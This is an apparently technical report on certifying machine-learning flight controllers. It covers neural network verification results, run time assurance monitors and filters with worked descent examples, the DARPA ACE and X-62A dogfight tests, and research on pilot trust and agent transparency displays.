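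Many networks use a unit called the ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero if it is not. A network with 300 of these units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, far too many to check separately. The best verifiers instead calculate upper and lower limits on each unit's output across the whole region of inputs. If the limits on the final output satisfy the property, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and recalculates the limits for each.

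A one-unit example shows why splitting helps. Suppose a network outputs max(0, *x*) − *x*, where *x* lies between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term contributes at most 1, so adding the two limits gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the property. If the verifier treats positive and negative *x* separately, the output is 0 in the first case and −*x*, which is at most 1, in the second, so the property holds. In large networks, however, the number of cases can double with every split.

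Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives some of the 2026 results for the highest-scoring tool, α,β-CROWN.

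| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten rules about its advice over ranges of aircraft states | 139 proved, 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Controller for a simplified two-dimensional quadcopter | 275 | Stability within set regions | 68 proved, 12 disproved, out of 80 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple linear formula | 59 proved, 1 disproved, out of 60 |
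| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Set changes to chosen pixels do not change the label | 18 proved out of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | A change of up to 1/255 in every pixel does not change the label | 123 proved out of 200, the rest unsettled |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Set changes to the pixels do not change the label | None proved, 36 disproved, out of 45 |

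The ACAS Xu result is the most relevant to flight. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a time limit of just under two minutes per problem. The 47 counterexamples are also useful because they show engineers exactly where a network breaks a rule.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but left many open on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The difficulty depends on the type of network, the property being checked and the width of the input region. A proof for VGG16 covers specified changes to the pixels of particular images. It does not cover other images, fog or vehicles absent from the network's training data.

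Some of the regions are extremely small. One set of problems concerns whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves, in one example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A stable answer may also be wrong, since the two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but verification remains difficult. One image classifier trained this way labelled 85% of test images correctly, but the verifier could confirm for only 60% that the label was correct and would stay the same if the image changed slightly. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

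Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect or unsupported answer from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. That claim should be treated with caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The problem set was also a poor test of false proofs, since the creators of the problem set had already removed the cases in which they could find counterexamples.

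Rounding is another source of doubt, since many verifiers treat numbers as exact while computers round them. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that other software can check, which would be more useful to a certifier than the tool's result alone.

Engineers can prove precise statements about small control networks over useful ranges of conditions, and about large image classifiers under limited changes to particular images. They are far from proving that an aircraft will choose sensible tactics or recognise a tank, partly because nobody can write either requirement as a formula. Topcu and colleagues regard the lack of clear requirements as a major bottleneck for verification.

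### A monitor, a backup and a switch

Run time assurance avoids the need to prove that the complex software is safe, because a simple monitor can override it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts:

- The primary controller flies the mission. It can be a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot.
- The backup controller performs a simple recovery, such as a climb.
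- The monitor works out whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe.
- The switch passes on the primary controller's commands while the backup still has room to work, and the backup's commands when it is about to run out.

In the most common design, engineers verify everything except the primary controller to a high standard. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) notes that this lets a designer isolate the unverified parts.

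The monitor must act before the aircraft reaches a limit, because by then a violation may be unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set of safe states, from which the aircraft can go on obeying the rules indefinitely. In their example, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. At 31 metres it is obeying the rule, but it may be closing too fast to avoid breaking it.

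A monitor can apply this distinction many times a second. It predicts where the primary controller's next command would take the aircraft, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point. The monitor allows the command if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere the aircraft can safely remain, such as a circle at a safe height. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

The safety argument resembles a proof by induction. The aircraft starts in a state from which the backup works, and the monitor permits only commands that lead to another such state. If a command would lead to any other state, the backup can take over from the current one. The argument does not depend on how the primary controller makes decisions, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a pilot. It does assume that the monitor's model of the aircraft is accurate.

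The backup can be complex too, as long as the monitor checks each path it proposes. When the backup fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last path that passed the check. Designers can also calculate the safe states before flight, which saves computing time on board but becomes impractical for complicated aircraft. Simulating the backup in flight scales better, though predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

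Designers also need a rule for returning control. If the switch returns control as soon as the danger passes, the aircraft may switch back and forth rapidly between the two controllers near the boundary. The switch can instead continue the recovery until a separate condition is met. The F-16's ground collision system, for example, waits for a clear path.

### A descent towards a floor

The calculation is simple for an aircraft that only moves up and down. Suppose it is descending at 100 metres per second towards a minimum permitted height, the floor. Its backup takes half a second to act, then can accelerate it upwards at 39 m/s², roughly a 5g pull minus 1g for gravity.

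During the delay the aircraft falls 100 × 0.5 = 50 metres. It then needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 100²/(2 × 39) ≈ 128 metres to stop descending, where *v* is its speed and *a* its upward acceleration. The monitor must therefore act by the time the aircraft is 178 metres above the floor. In general the height is

*H* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *τ* is the delay. Modest changes in the assumptions move the boundary a long way.

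| Case | Fall during delay | Fall during recovery | Height at which the monitor must act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 50 m | 128 m | 178 m |
| Descent at 120 m/s | 60 m | 185 m | 245 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 100 m | 128 m | 228 m |
| Upward acceleration of 30 m/s² | 50 m | 167 m | 217 m |

A 20% increase in speed raises the boundary by 37%, because the recovery distance grows with the square of the speed. Battle damage or a heavy load might cause the reduced acceleration in the last row. If the monitor still used 39 m/s², it would act 39 metres too late.

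A real monitor needs more height than this. If it checked 12 times a second, the aircraft could descend up to 8 metres past the boundary before the next check, and the altimeter also has errors. The example also assumes the primary controller does not steepen the dive during the delay.

### The smallest safe correction

A switch replaces the primary controller's command completely, while a filter changes it only as much as safety requires. At each moment, the filter computes the command *u* that satisfies a safety condition and is closest to the desired command *u*_des, by minimising ‖*u* − *u*_des‖².

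To state the condition, engineers define a function *h* of the aircraft's state *x*, which here consists of height and speed. The function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. If the state changes at a rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* is the change that happens without a command and *g* is the effect of the command, the control-barrier condition is

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

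The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. On the right, *α* is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The aircraft may approach the boundary quickly when it is far away, must approach more slowly as it gets nearer, and may not cross it. At the boundary, *h* must not decrease, a requirement that goes back to a theorem by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo.

In the vertical example without the delay, *h* = *z* − *v*²/(2*a*), where *z* is the height above the floor. This is the height the aircraft would have left after a full recovery. If the designer chooses *α*(*h*) = *kh*, the condition becomes

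*u* ≥ *a*(1 − *kh*/*v*),

where *u* is now the upward acceleration. With *k* at 0.5 per second, an aircraft descending at 100 m/s has to accelerate upwards at 5.5 m/s² or more at a height of 300 metres. At 200 metres and the same speed it would need 25 m/s², and at 128 metres the full 39. If the primary controller already commands that much, the filter leaves the command alone.

A filter that makes the smallest correction can intervene earlier than a switch. This filter begins to reduce a steady 100 m/s descent at 328 metres, whereas a switch without a delay would not act until 128 metres and would then pull as hard as possible. With *k* at 5, the filter would not act until 148 metres, but its correction would build up much faster. A filter therefore tends to give a smoother flight but interferes with the primary controller sooner than a switch does.

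Automatic recoveries that happen late and rarely suit F-16 pilots, but an uncrewed aircraft may benefit more from a filter that gently corrects its commands and lets it continue its task. However, an operator can more easily notice a switch to a recovery, because the aircraft suddenly performs a familiar manoeuvre. A filter could alter commands for minutes without anyone realising, unless the display showed it.

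Filters also need more computation, and the designer has to show that an acceptable command exists in every safe state. This is easy to show here because the condition never requires more than 39 m/s² inside the safe region. An aircraft that must stay within several limits at once may have no command that satisfies them all.

### What the operator gains

To keep this aircraft from hitting the ground, the operator has to know where the boundary lies, what the backup will do and when it will return control, but does not have to understand the neural network that flies the rest of the time. A display could show the boundary as a height that rises and falls with the rate of descent, so that the operator does not have to calculate *v*²/(2*a*) during a mission.

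A safety monitor weakens the link between capability and complexity that troubled Endsley, at least for safety limits. Hobbs and colleagues note that a more complex primary controller does not make the whole system harder to prove safe, and engineers need not repeat the proof when they change that controller. The crew's knowledge also lasts longer, because the boundary and the recovery stay the same after an update, even if the new controller reaches the boundary more often.

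It also makes the testing problem more manageable. Suppose the controller would break a limit once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup would fail to prevent it once in 1,000 attempts. Together they would allow one accident per million hours. Testers could support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure, which means 3,000 flight hours for the controller and 3,000 deliberate recoveries for the monitor, in place of three million flight hours. (Each claim has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.)

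The saving depends on the monitor being no more likely to fail when the controller fails than at other times. If both rely on the same altimeter, one fault could cause the controller to dive and the monitor to allow it. Multiplying the two failure rates would then greatly overstate the aircraft's safety. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that run time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

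A crew needs to predict more than whether an aircraft will stay within its safety limits. In the earlier example of a software update that sent an uncrewed jet across a fighter's path, a monitor that enforced a minimum distance might prevent the collision, but the turn would still surprise the pilot. The monitor also wouldn't help the pilot judge whether the jet was likely to find its target.

### What airworthiness standards ask for

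Hobbs and Li list the main standards that engineers consult. ARP4754 and ARP4761 cover the development and safety assessment of civil aircraft, DO-178 covers airborne software, and DO-333 explains how formal methods can provide some of the evidence DO-178 requires. For military aircraft, MIL-HDBK-516C gives airworthiness criteria and MIL-STD-882E describes how to assess risk.

DO-178 suits software in which developers can trace each piece of code to a requirement. It is a poor fit for neural networks, because no single number in a network corresponds to a requirement. A network's code also consists mostly of the same multiplications whatever it has learned, so a test can run every line and reveal little about the network's behaviour.

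MIL-STD-882E combines the severity of an accident with its likelihood, and officials decide whether to accept the risk, rather than holding every system to one failure rate. A loss of $10 million or more counts as catastrophic, as does a death, so the loss of an expensive uncrewed jet could fall into the same category as the death of a pilot. In the standard's risk matrix, a catastrophic accident is a medium risk if improbable, serious if remote and high if any more likely.

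The standard closest to this problem is ASTM F3269, which concerns uncrewed aircraft that contain complex functions. First published in 2017, it was the first standard for run time assurance on such aircraft. The original version followed the switching design, and the 2021 revision also allowed filters. It is an industry standard, so a manufacturer still needs an airworthiness authority to accept it as a way of meeting the authority's rules.

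In 2023 Hobbs and Li considered run time assurance the most likely route to certifying advanced controllers in the near term. They found that CoDANN, a European project on assuring neural networks, had concentrated on uses such as machine perception. They called for more research on criteria for reinforcement learning, a common way of training controllers in which software learns by trial and error.

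An applicant's strongest case therefore probably rests on a conventional, fully verified monitor and backup around a controller that no longer learns in service. It would also include test evidence for the controller and limits on where the aircraft may fly. Britain's Military Aviation Authority also recommends fixed models for early systems. This case would cover the aircraft's safety in flight, but the officials responsible for the mission would need other evidence that the controller could do its job well.

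### What a monitor cannot do

A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can write down and sensors can measure, such as height, distance, speed and the edge of a permitted area. It cannot enforce a rule like "Do not attack civilians", because it would have to recognise a civilian, which is the kind of judgement that makes the primary controller hard to verify.

Faulty sensors can make a recovery dangerous, so engineers add checks for missing signals and implausible values, as Hobbs and colleagues describe. The F-16's system goes into standby when its data is unreliable, which works because a pilot is flying. On an uncrewed jet, standby would leave no protection against errors by the unverified controller, so the designer would have to provide another backup, such as a climb that needs fewer sensors.

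Monitors can also conflict with one another. If an aircraft is flying low beneath another, its ground monitor may command a climb while its air collision monitor commands a descent. The US system that integrates ground and air collision avoidance takes both dangers into account when selecting a manoeuvre. Designing the two monitors together gives better results but costs much more and takes longer.

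Engineers can instead keep the monitors separate and have the switch respond to the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. This makes each monitor easier to verify and replace, but makes the switch harder to verify. The aircraft may also break one limit to stay within another, for example by leaving its permitted area to avoid a hill. Crews would need to know the order of priority as well as the individual limits.

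A takeover can still surprise an operator who knows all this. An aircraft that abandons its task and climbs hard may look to a remote operator as if it has malfunctioned. A fighter pilot flying close above it is in more immediate danger, because a monitor designed only to avoid the ground could send it up into the pilot's aircraft. The crew need to see that a recovery has begun and what caused it, and to practise resuming the task afterwards.

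If a monitor's boundaries are adjustable, pilots must also remember which setting is active. F-16 pilots can choose a normal setting or one with smaller safety margins for low flying. A pilot who forgets which one is active could expect more protection than the system will give. Watchkeeper crews similarly did not know how an override had changed their landing software.

Safety monitors can do almost nothing about bad tactics. A controller can stay within every limit and still choose the wrong target, waste its fuel or fly into an ambush. An enemy who learns the limits may even be able to exploit them, for instance by forcing the aircraft low and waiting for the predictable climb. Monitors can make it safer to test a machine's tactics, as engineers have tried to do with machine-learning pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16, but someone still has to judge whether the tactics are good.

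## Machine-learning pilots in the X-62A test aircraft

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology for the Pentagon, began a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). DARPA wanted software that could fly a dogfight, a close-range fight between manoeuvring aircraft, while the pilot in the cockpit managed the wider battle. This works only if the pilot trusts the software enough to look away from it, so DARPA also set out to measure pilots' trust.

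DARPA also saw the dogfight as a way to learn how to test such software in the air. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) quotes Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying the lessons apply to any task an autonomous system might be given. That may be optimistic, since a dogfight has one opponent and usually a clear winner, while many tactical tasks have neither.

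### Learning to dogfight in a simulator

The programme began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest that ended in August 2020. Eight teams built agents (programs that observe a situation and choose what to do) to fly a detailed simulation of the F-16. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that came second.

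They trained it by reinforcement learning. Fifty times a second, the agent received a description of both aircraft and set its own ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. It did damage by keeping the opponent inside a 2-degree cone ahead of its nose, at a distance *d* of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500,

so an agent at 500 feet did damage twice as fast as one at 1,750 feet. A fight lasted up to 300 seconds, and an aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost.

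A beginner rarely gets an opponent inside such a narrow cone, so an agent rewarded only for damage might never learn anything. Pope and colleagues added rewards based on expert knowledge of what makes a good position. They separately trained three sets of responses for different situations, then trained a selector to switch between them during the fight. Their agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons course 5–0. The agent that won the contest also defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

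The simulator gave the agents information that no pilot gets in a real fight, including the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor error. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the early simulations had no rules about how "not to break the airplane" (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). Some of the winning manoeuvres might therefore have overloaded a real F-16.

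### Preparing the agents for flight

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other types of aircraft. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents for its first ACE flights.

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the company's own account of how it trained its agents. They fought millions of simulated dogfights a day in a league, in which the best agents met steadily stronger opponents. Before an agent could fly, it was expected to win more than 90% of the fights in which it started on the offensive and lose fewer than 10% of those in which it started on the defensive. Engineers also measured how smoothly it used the controls and how accurately it aimed, then ran it on the aircraft's hardware on the ground.

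In flight, an engagement had to stop if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The AlphaDogfight scoring had allowed fights down to 1,000 feet and gave the most points for damage at a range of 500 feet. An agent trained on that scoring would have had an incentive to break both flight rules, so engineers had to change what the agents learned as well as add external limits.

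DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes the Pentagon's description of this work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods". The team trained and tested the agents to stay within the flight envelope, avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and follow combat training rules, such as firing only when the line of fire was clear. Training can make an agent very likely to obey a rule, but nobody had proved that these agents always would. Shield AI says its priority is "near-zero" safety violations.

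The aircraft itself mainly protected the crew. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. This is a form of run time assurance. The safety pilot can also disengage the controller at any time.

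### The first flights

The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between ACE and the laboratory's own programme for longer-range combat. All the opponents were simulated in the X-62A's computers. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* gives a total of 17 hours for the ACE tests, presumably of flying time.

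Engineers could switch from one programme's agents to the other's in minutes. They could also update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they loaded agents from laptops beside the aircraft and sometimes loaded them after take-off.

An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said the design of the safety trips made such fast changes possible without airworthiness problems. The trips stayed the same no matter how often the agents changed, but they could not show that the latest agent would fight well or behave as the crew expected.

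Hefron said the flights had no major problems but did show "some differences" from the simulations. DARPA did not give details, but Shield AI says that in its early flights, its agent closed on the opponent too aggressively when trying to get into position for a gunshot. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to range, to make the approach steadier. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and the company says precision and safety improved in the next tests.

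The agent had met its benchmarks in simulation despite this fault, which suggests that the simulation rewarded behavior that worked less well in the air. Pilots could see the problem because they knew what a sound gun attack looks like. A similar fault would be harder to spot in a task for which pilots had no established technique.

### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with the two aircraft approaching nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

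If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, the two aircraft would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who needed half a second to notice a mistake and react would have had about 0.6 seconds left to change the X-62A's path. In a head-on pass, the crew therefore depended heavily on the agent's training and on limits that stopped the fight early enough.

The agent received the F-16's state directly, so it did not have to find the aircraft with sensors. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* notes that the two aircraft exchanged data throughout. According to Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, this simplifies the problem because the adversary's state may take fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could produce megabits of data every second. Sensors also lose targets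 and report false ones, and an enemy would not transmit its position. Search, an Air Force test pilot, was arguing for a cheaper training tool of his own, but James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the dogfights, later confirmed the limitation, saying that the agents on the X-62A had worked with "perfect" information.

Officials have not said who won the dogfights, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued that the question missed much of what the team had tested. The closest thing to a result is a December 2023 remark by Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, after a DARPA briefing. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not make clear whether he meant the flights or the simulations.

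Kendall attributed the advantage to speed, saying that a pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act while the AI takes a microsecond. An agent that acts 50 times a second, as those in AlphaDogfight did, can take up to 20 milliseconds to respond to something new. This is still at least ten times faster than a pilot, but thousands of times slower than Kendall's figure. The speed advantage also matters less if the agent has to wait for a sensor to find the target.

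### What 21 flights can show

The Pentagon counts 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights, which would make the total higher. Kohler said the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same about the earlier flights.

This sounds more reassuring than it is. If *p* is the chance that a pilot has to take over on any one flight, the chance of 21 flights without a takeover is (1 − *p*)²¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the record cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

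*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13.

A record with no takeovers would still be compatible with a true rate of 13%, or about one takeover in every eight flights. The real rate may be far lower, but showing that it was below 1% would take 299 flights without a takeover. Likewise, 17 hours without a takeover would rule out only rates above about one every six hours.

Even the 13% figure assumes that the flights were independent trials of the same system, which they were not. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, and the agents came from several developers. If only five flights were relevant to a particular agent, the upper limit would rise to 45%.

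The team also flew the easier manoeuvres first, so many of the flights provide little evidence about nose-to-nose passes. Each flight included several test points, and counting each one as a trial would give a larger sample. But test points on the same flight share an aircraft, a crew and often an agent, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten separate flights. Working out the right number of trials requires knowing which agent flew each test point and under what conditions.

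The safety pilots' record also leaves out the automatic trips, in which the aircraft disengaged the agent itself and the pilot had no need to. There seems to be no public count of these trips. The Air Current adds that the AI had control only under tightly constrained conditions. The record therefore reflects the combination of agents, safety trips and test limits, and an agent without those trips and limits could do much worse.

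Breaking Defense reported Valpiani's concern that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The flights showed that machine-learning software could fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres with strong safeguards in place, and they gave engineers a quick way to find faults. They provided only a small, early part of the evidence a certifier needs about how often the software fails.

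### Whether pilots could look away

In May 2024 Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). The flight was good publicity for ACE but weak evidence about trust in the agents, because he could also rely on the safety pilot and the trips. The programme studied trust more carefully in a separate set of flights.

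The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory ran experiments in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, with cockpit sensors recording the pilot's physical responses. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with nine pilots. Each pilot acted as a mission manager while an autonomous agent nominally flew the same aircraft in a dogfight. The pilot had to work on the management task and monitor the agent in nine scenarios.

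Highland and colleagues looked for signs of trust that they could measure during the flight without stopping to ask the pilot. They recorded whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot checked on it and the pilot's mental workload. They also tracked eye movements and performance on the management task, and compared the results with conventional trust ratings. They concluded that these measures could indicate trust in real time, but left it to later work to determine whether the pilots had trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

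Judging whether a pilot's trust is well calibrated is difficult because researchers need to know how the agent behaved, or would have behaved, as well as what the pilot did. Suppose a pilot disengages an agent in two fights out of 20. If the agent was about to break a safety limit in those two fights and no others, the pilot's trust was well calibrated. If the agent would have been safe in both, the pilot under-trusted it. If the agent also broke limits in four fights that the pilot left alone, the pilot over-trusted it in those four. The pilot's behaviour could look the same in all three cases. Researchers could rerun each interrupted fight in a simulator, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

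A second published study, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), tested a system designed to calibrate how pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres with and without the system. With it, they performed better on the tasks, trusted the agents more and had a lower mental workload. ACE paid for part of the study.

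The agents in this experiment only appeared to control the aircraft. This makes a study safer and easier to run, but pilots who knew this might have watched the agent less closely than they would in a real fight. The rise in trust is also hard to interpret, because it is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before. The improvement in task performance is more useful evidence, because the purpose of ACE was to free pilots for other work.

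DARPA also held a trust test in simulators in January 2023 and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. No result from either seems to be public. The published work shows that researchers can measure signs of trust aboard a manoeuvring jet and influence them, but not that pilots know when a dogfighting agent is about to fail.

### Manoeuvres that pilots did not expect

ACE demonstrations on the X-62A continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles, in a project called Have Remy. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Have Remy was the first time a Lockheed Martin AI system directly controlled the aircraft.

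To bridge the gap between simulation and flight, the engineers trained agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. They hoped the real aircraft would behave like some combination of these variations, so that an agent that could handle them all could also handle real flight. Aerospace America reports that the best agents then moved on to more realistic simulations, and that students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly. At least five agents flew in about half a dozen live flights in autumn 2025.

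The agents usually did what the crew expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, so the crew floated in their seats. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said agents sometimes did things a pilot would not recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile.

The participants judged the project a success because the agents' skills carried over from simulation to flight, and they stressed that beating every missile was not the aim. But a manoeuvre that carries over perfectly can still surprise an operator. The push to the left was uncomfortable for the two people in the aircraft, and could have been dangerous for a pilot flying close beside them who expected an ordinary left turn.

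### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

Lockheed Martin announced in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) that an agent in the X-62A had intercepted a T-38 training jet using data from an infrared sensor under the aircraft. The agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights in a project the Air Force calls Have Heat. This partly answers the objection about perfect information, because the agent used a sensor that fighters already carry. But the company did not report how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape, so the 27 intercepts do not establish a success rate.

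A parallel project tested improved safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to The War Zone. The Air Force is also adding a radar to the X-62A.

DARPA's follow-on to ACE, AI Reinforcements (AIR), aims to develop agents for multi-aircraft fights beyond visual range. It will use ordinary F-16s that engineers have modified under VENOM, a joint project with the Air Force. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* dates the first flights of the modified jets to June 2026 and the first flights under AI control to July. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says the engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software.

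On the first AIR flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took over again for the landing. Valpiani, who ran AIR until late July, told Aerospace America that the agents will have to use the same sensors that other F-16s carry and make decisions with the same incomplete information as human pilots. The agents will start with dogfights, move on to longer ranges and then fly in pairs. The last stage is four aircraft against four, which Valpiani said can take a new pilot one to two years to learn.

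Each stage will make it harder to know what an agent can do. In the 2023 dogfights, the agent had perfect information, so any surprising move had to come from its software or the opponent's manoeuvres. With real sensors, the agent may also be reacting to a false target that the pilot cannot see. With several aircraft, it may be responding to another agent's actions. When the flights were announced, Valpiani acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in war and how far anyone can trust it.

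The programme's new manager, Patrick Highland, led the L-29 trust study and so knows the problem of measuring trust at first hand. DARPA's *AIR* describes a plan to develop the agents on crewed F-16s and then transfer them to an uncrewed combat aircraft. That aircraft will have no safety pilot on board to take the controls after a safety trip, which could happen in the middle of a fight.

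## Experiments on aircraft that report their reasoning and their limits

During a mission, a remote operator must judge an uncrewed aircraft's limits mostly from a display. The display can show the reasons for a plan, the result the software predicts and the chance that the plan will succeed. Researchers have tested such displays mostly in simulators, often with students, to see whether they help people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

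### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen, a US Army researcher, and her colleagues proposed in 2014. An agent here is software that plans or acts with some independence, whether it controls one vehicle or advises a person who commands several. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains that the model starts from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting) and lists what an agent should report to support each one. The examples in the table are invented.

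| Level | What the agent reports | Example for an uncrewed jet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | Taking the northern route to photograph a bridge |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The northern route is longer but avoids a known radar |
| 3 | Its predictions, chance of success and uncertainty | Arrival in 14 minutes; 80% chance of a usable photograph; radar position uncertain |

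An operator who sees only the 80% figure can't tell whether it accounts for a second radar that intelligence officers found an hour ago. The reasons at level 2 would show that the software had included only one radar. The operator could then correct the plan, even though the software had reasoned soundly from its data.

Experimenters usually add the levels one on top of another, so their results say little about how well a forecast would work without reasons.

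### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

Mercado and colleagues reported the best-known test of the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). College students directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each student completed three blocks of eight missions. The display showed only the basic plan in one block, added the agent's reasoning in another, and added both the reasoning and predictions with their uncertainty in the third.

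The agent recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Accepting every recommendation would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time. Participants made better decisions as transparency increased, and with the fullest display they were best at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Their workload and response time did not increase.

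This is good evidence that reasons help people catch an agent's mistakes when they can compare its plan with information of their own, as the participants could. The experiment did not test whether an agent can warn of a limit that neither it nor the operator has any information about.

The fullest display also combined predictions with uncertainty, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two separated. As before, performance was highest when the display showed everything and workload did not rise, but participants took longer to decide. They had more to read, and the researchers had also moved the explanations from the map to a separate area below it, so either change could have slowed their decisions. The delay would matter mainly in urgent decisions.

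### When more information stopped helping

Selkowitz and colleagues tested four displays for a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. They understood its reasons and predicted its next state better when the display included the robot's own predictions. Also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit. The gains were modest, since the display accounted for about 6% of the variation in how well participants understood the robot's reasons. Workload did not differ between the displays.

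Extra information did harm in two Army experiments. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

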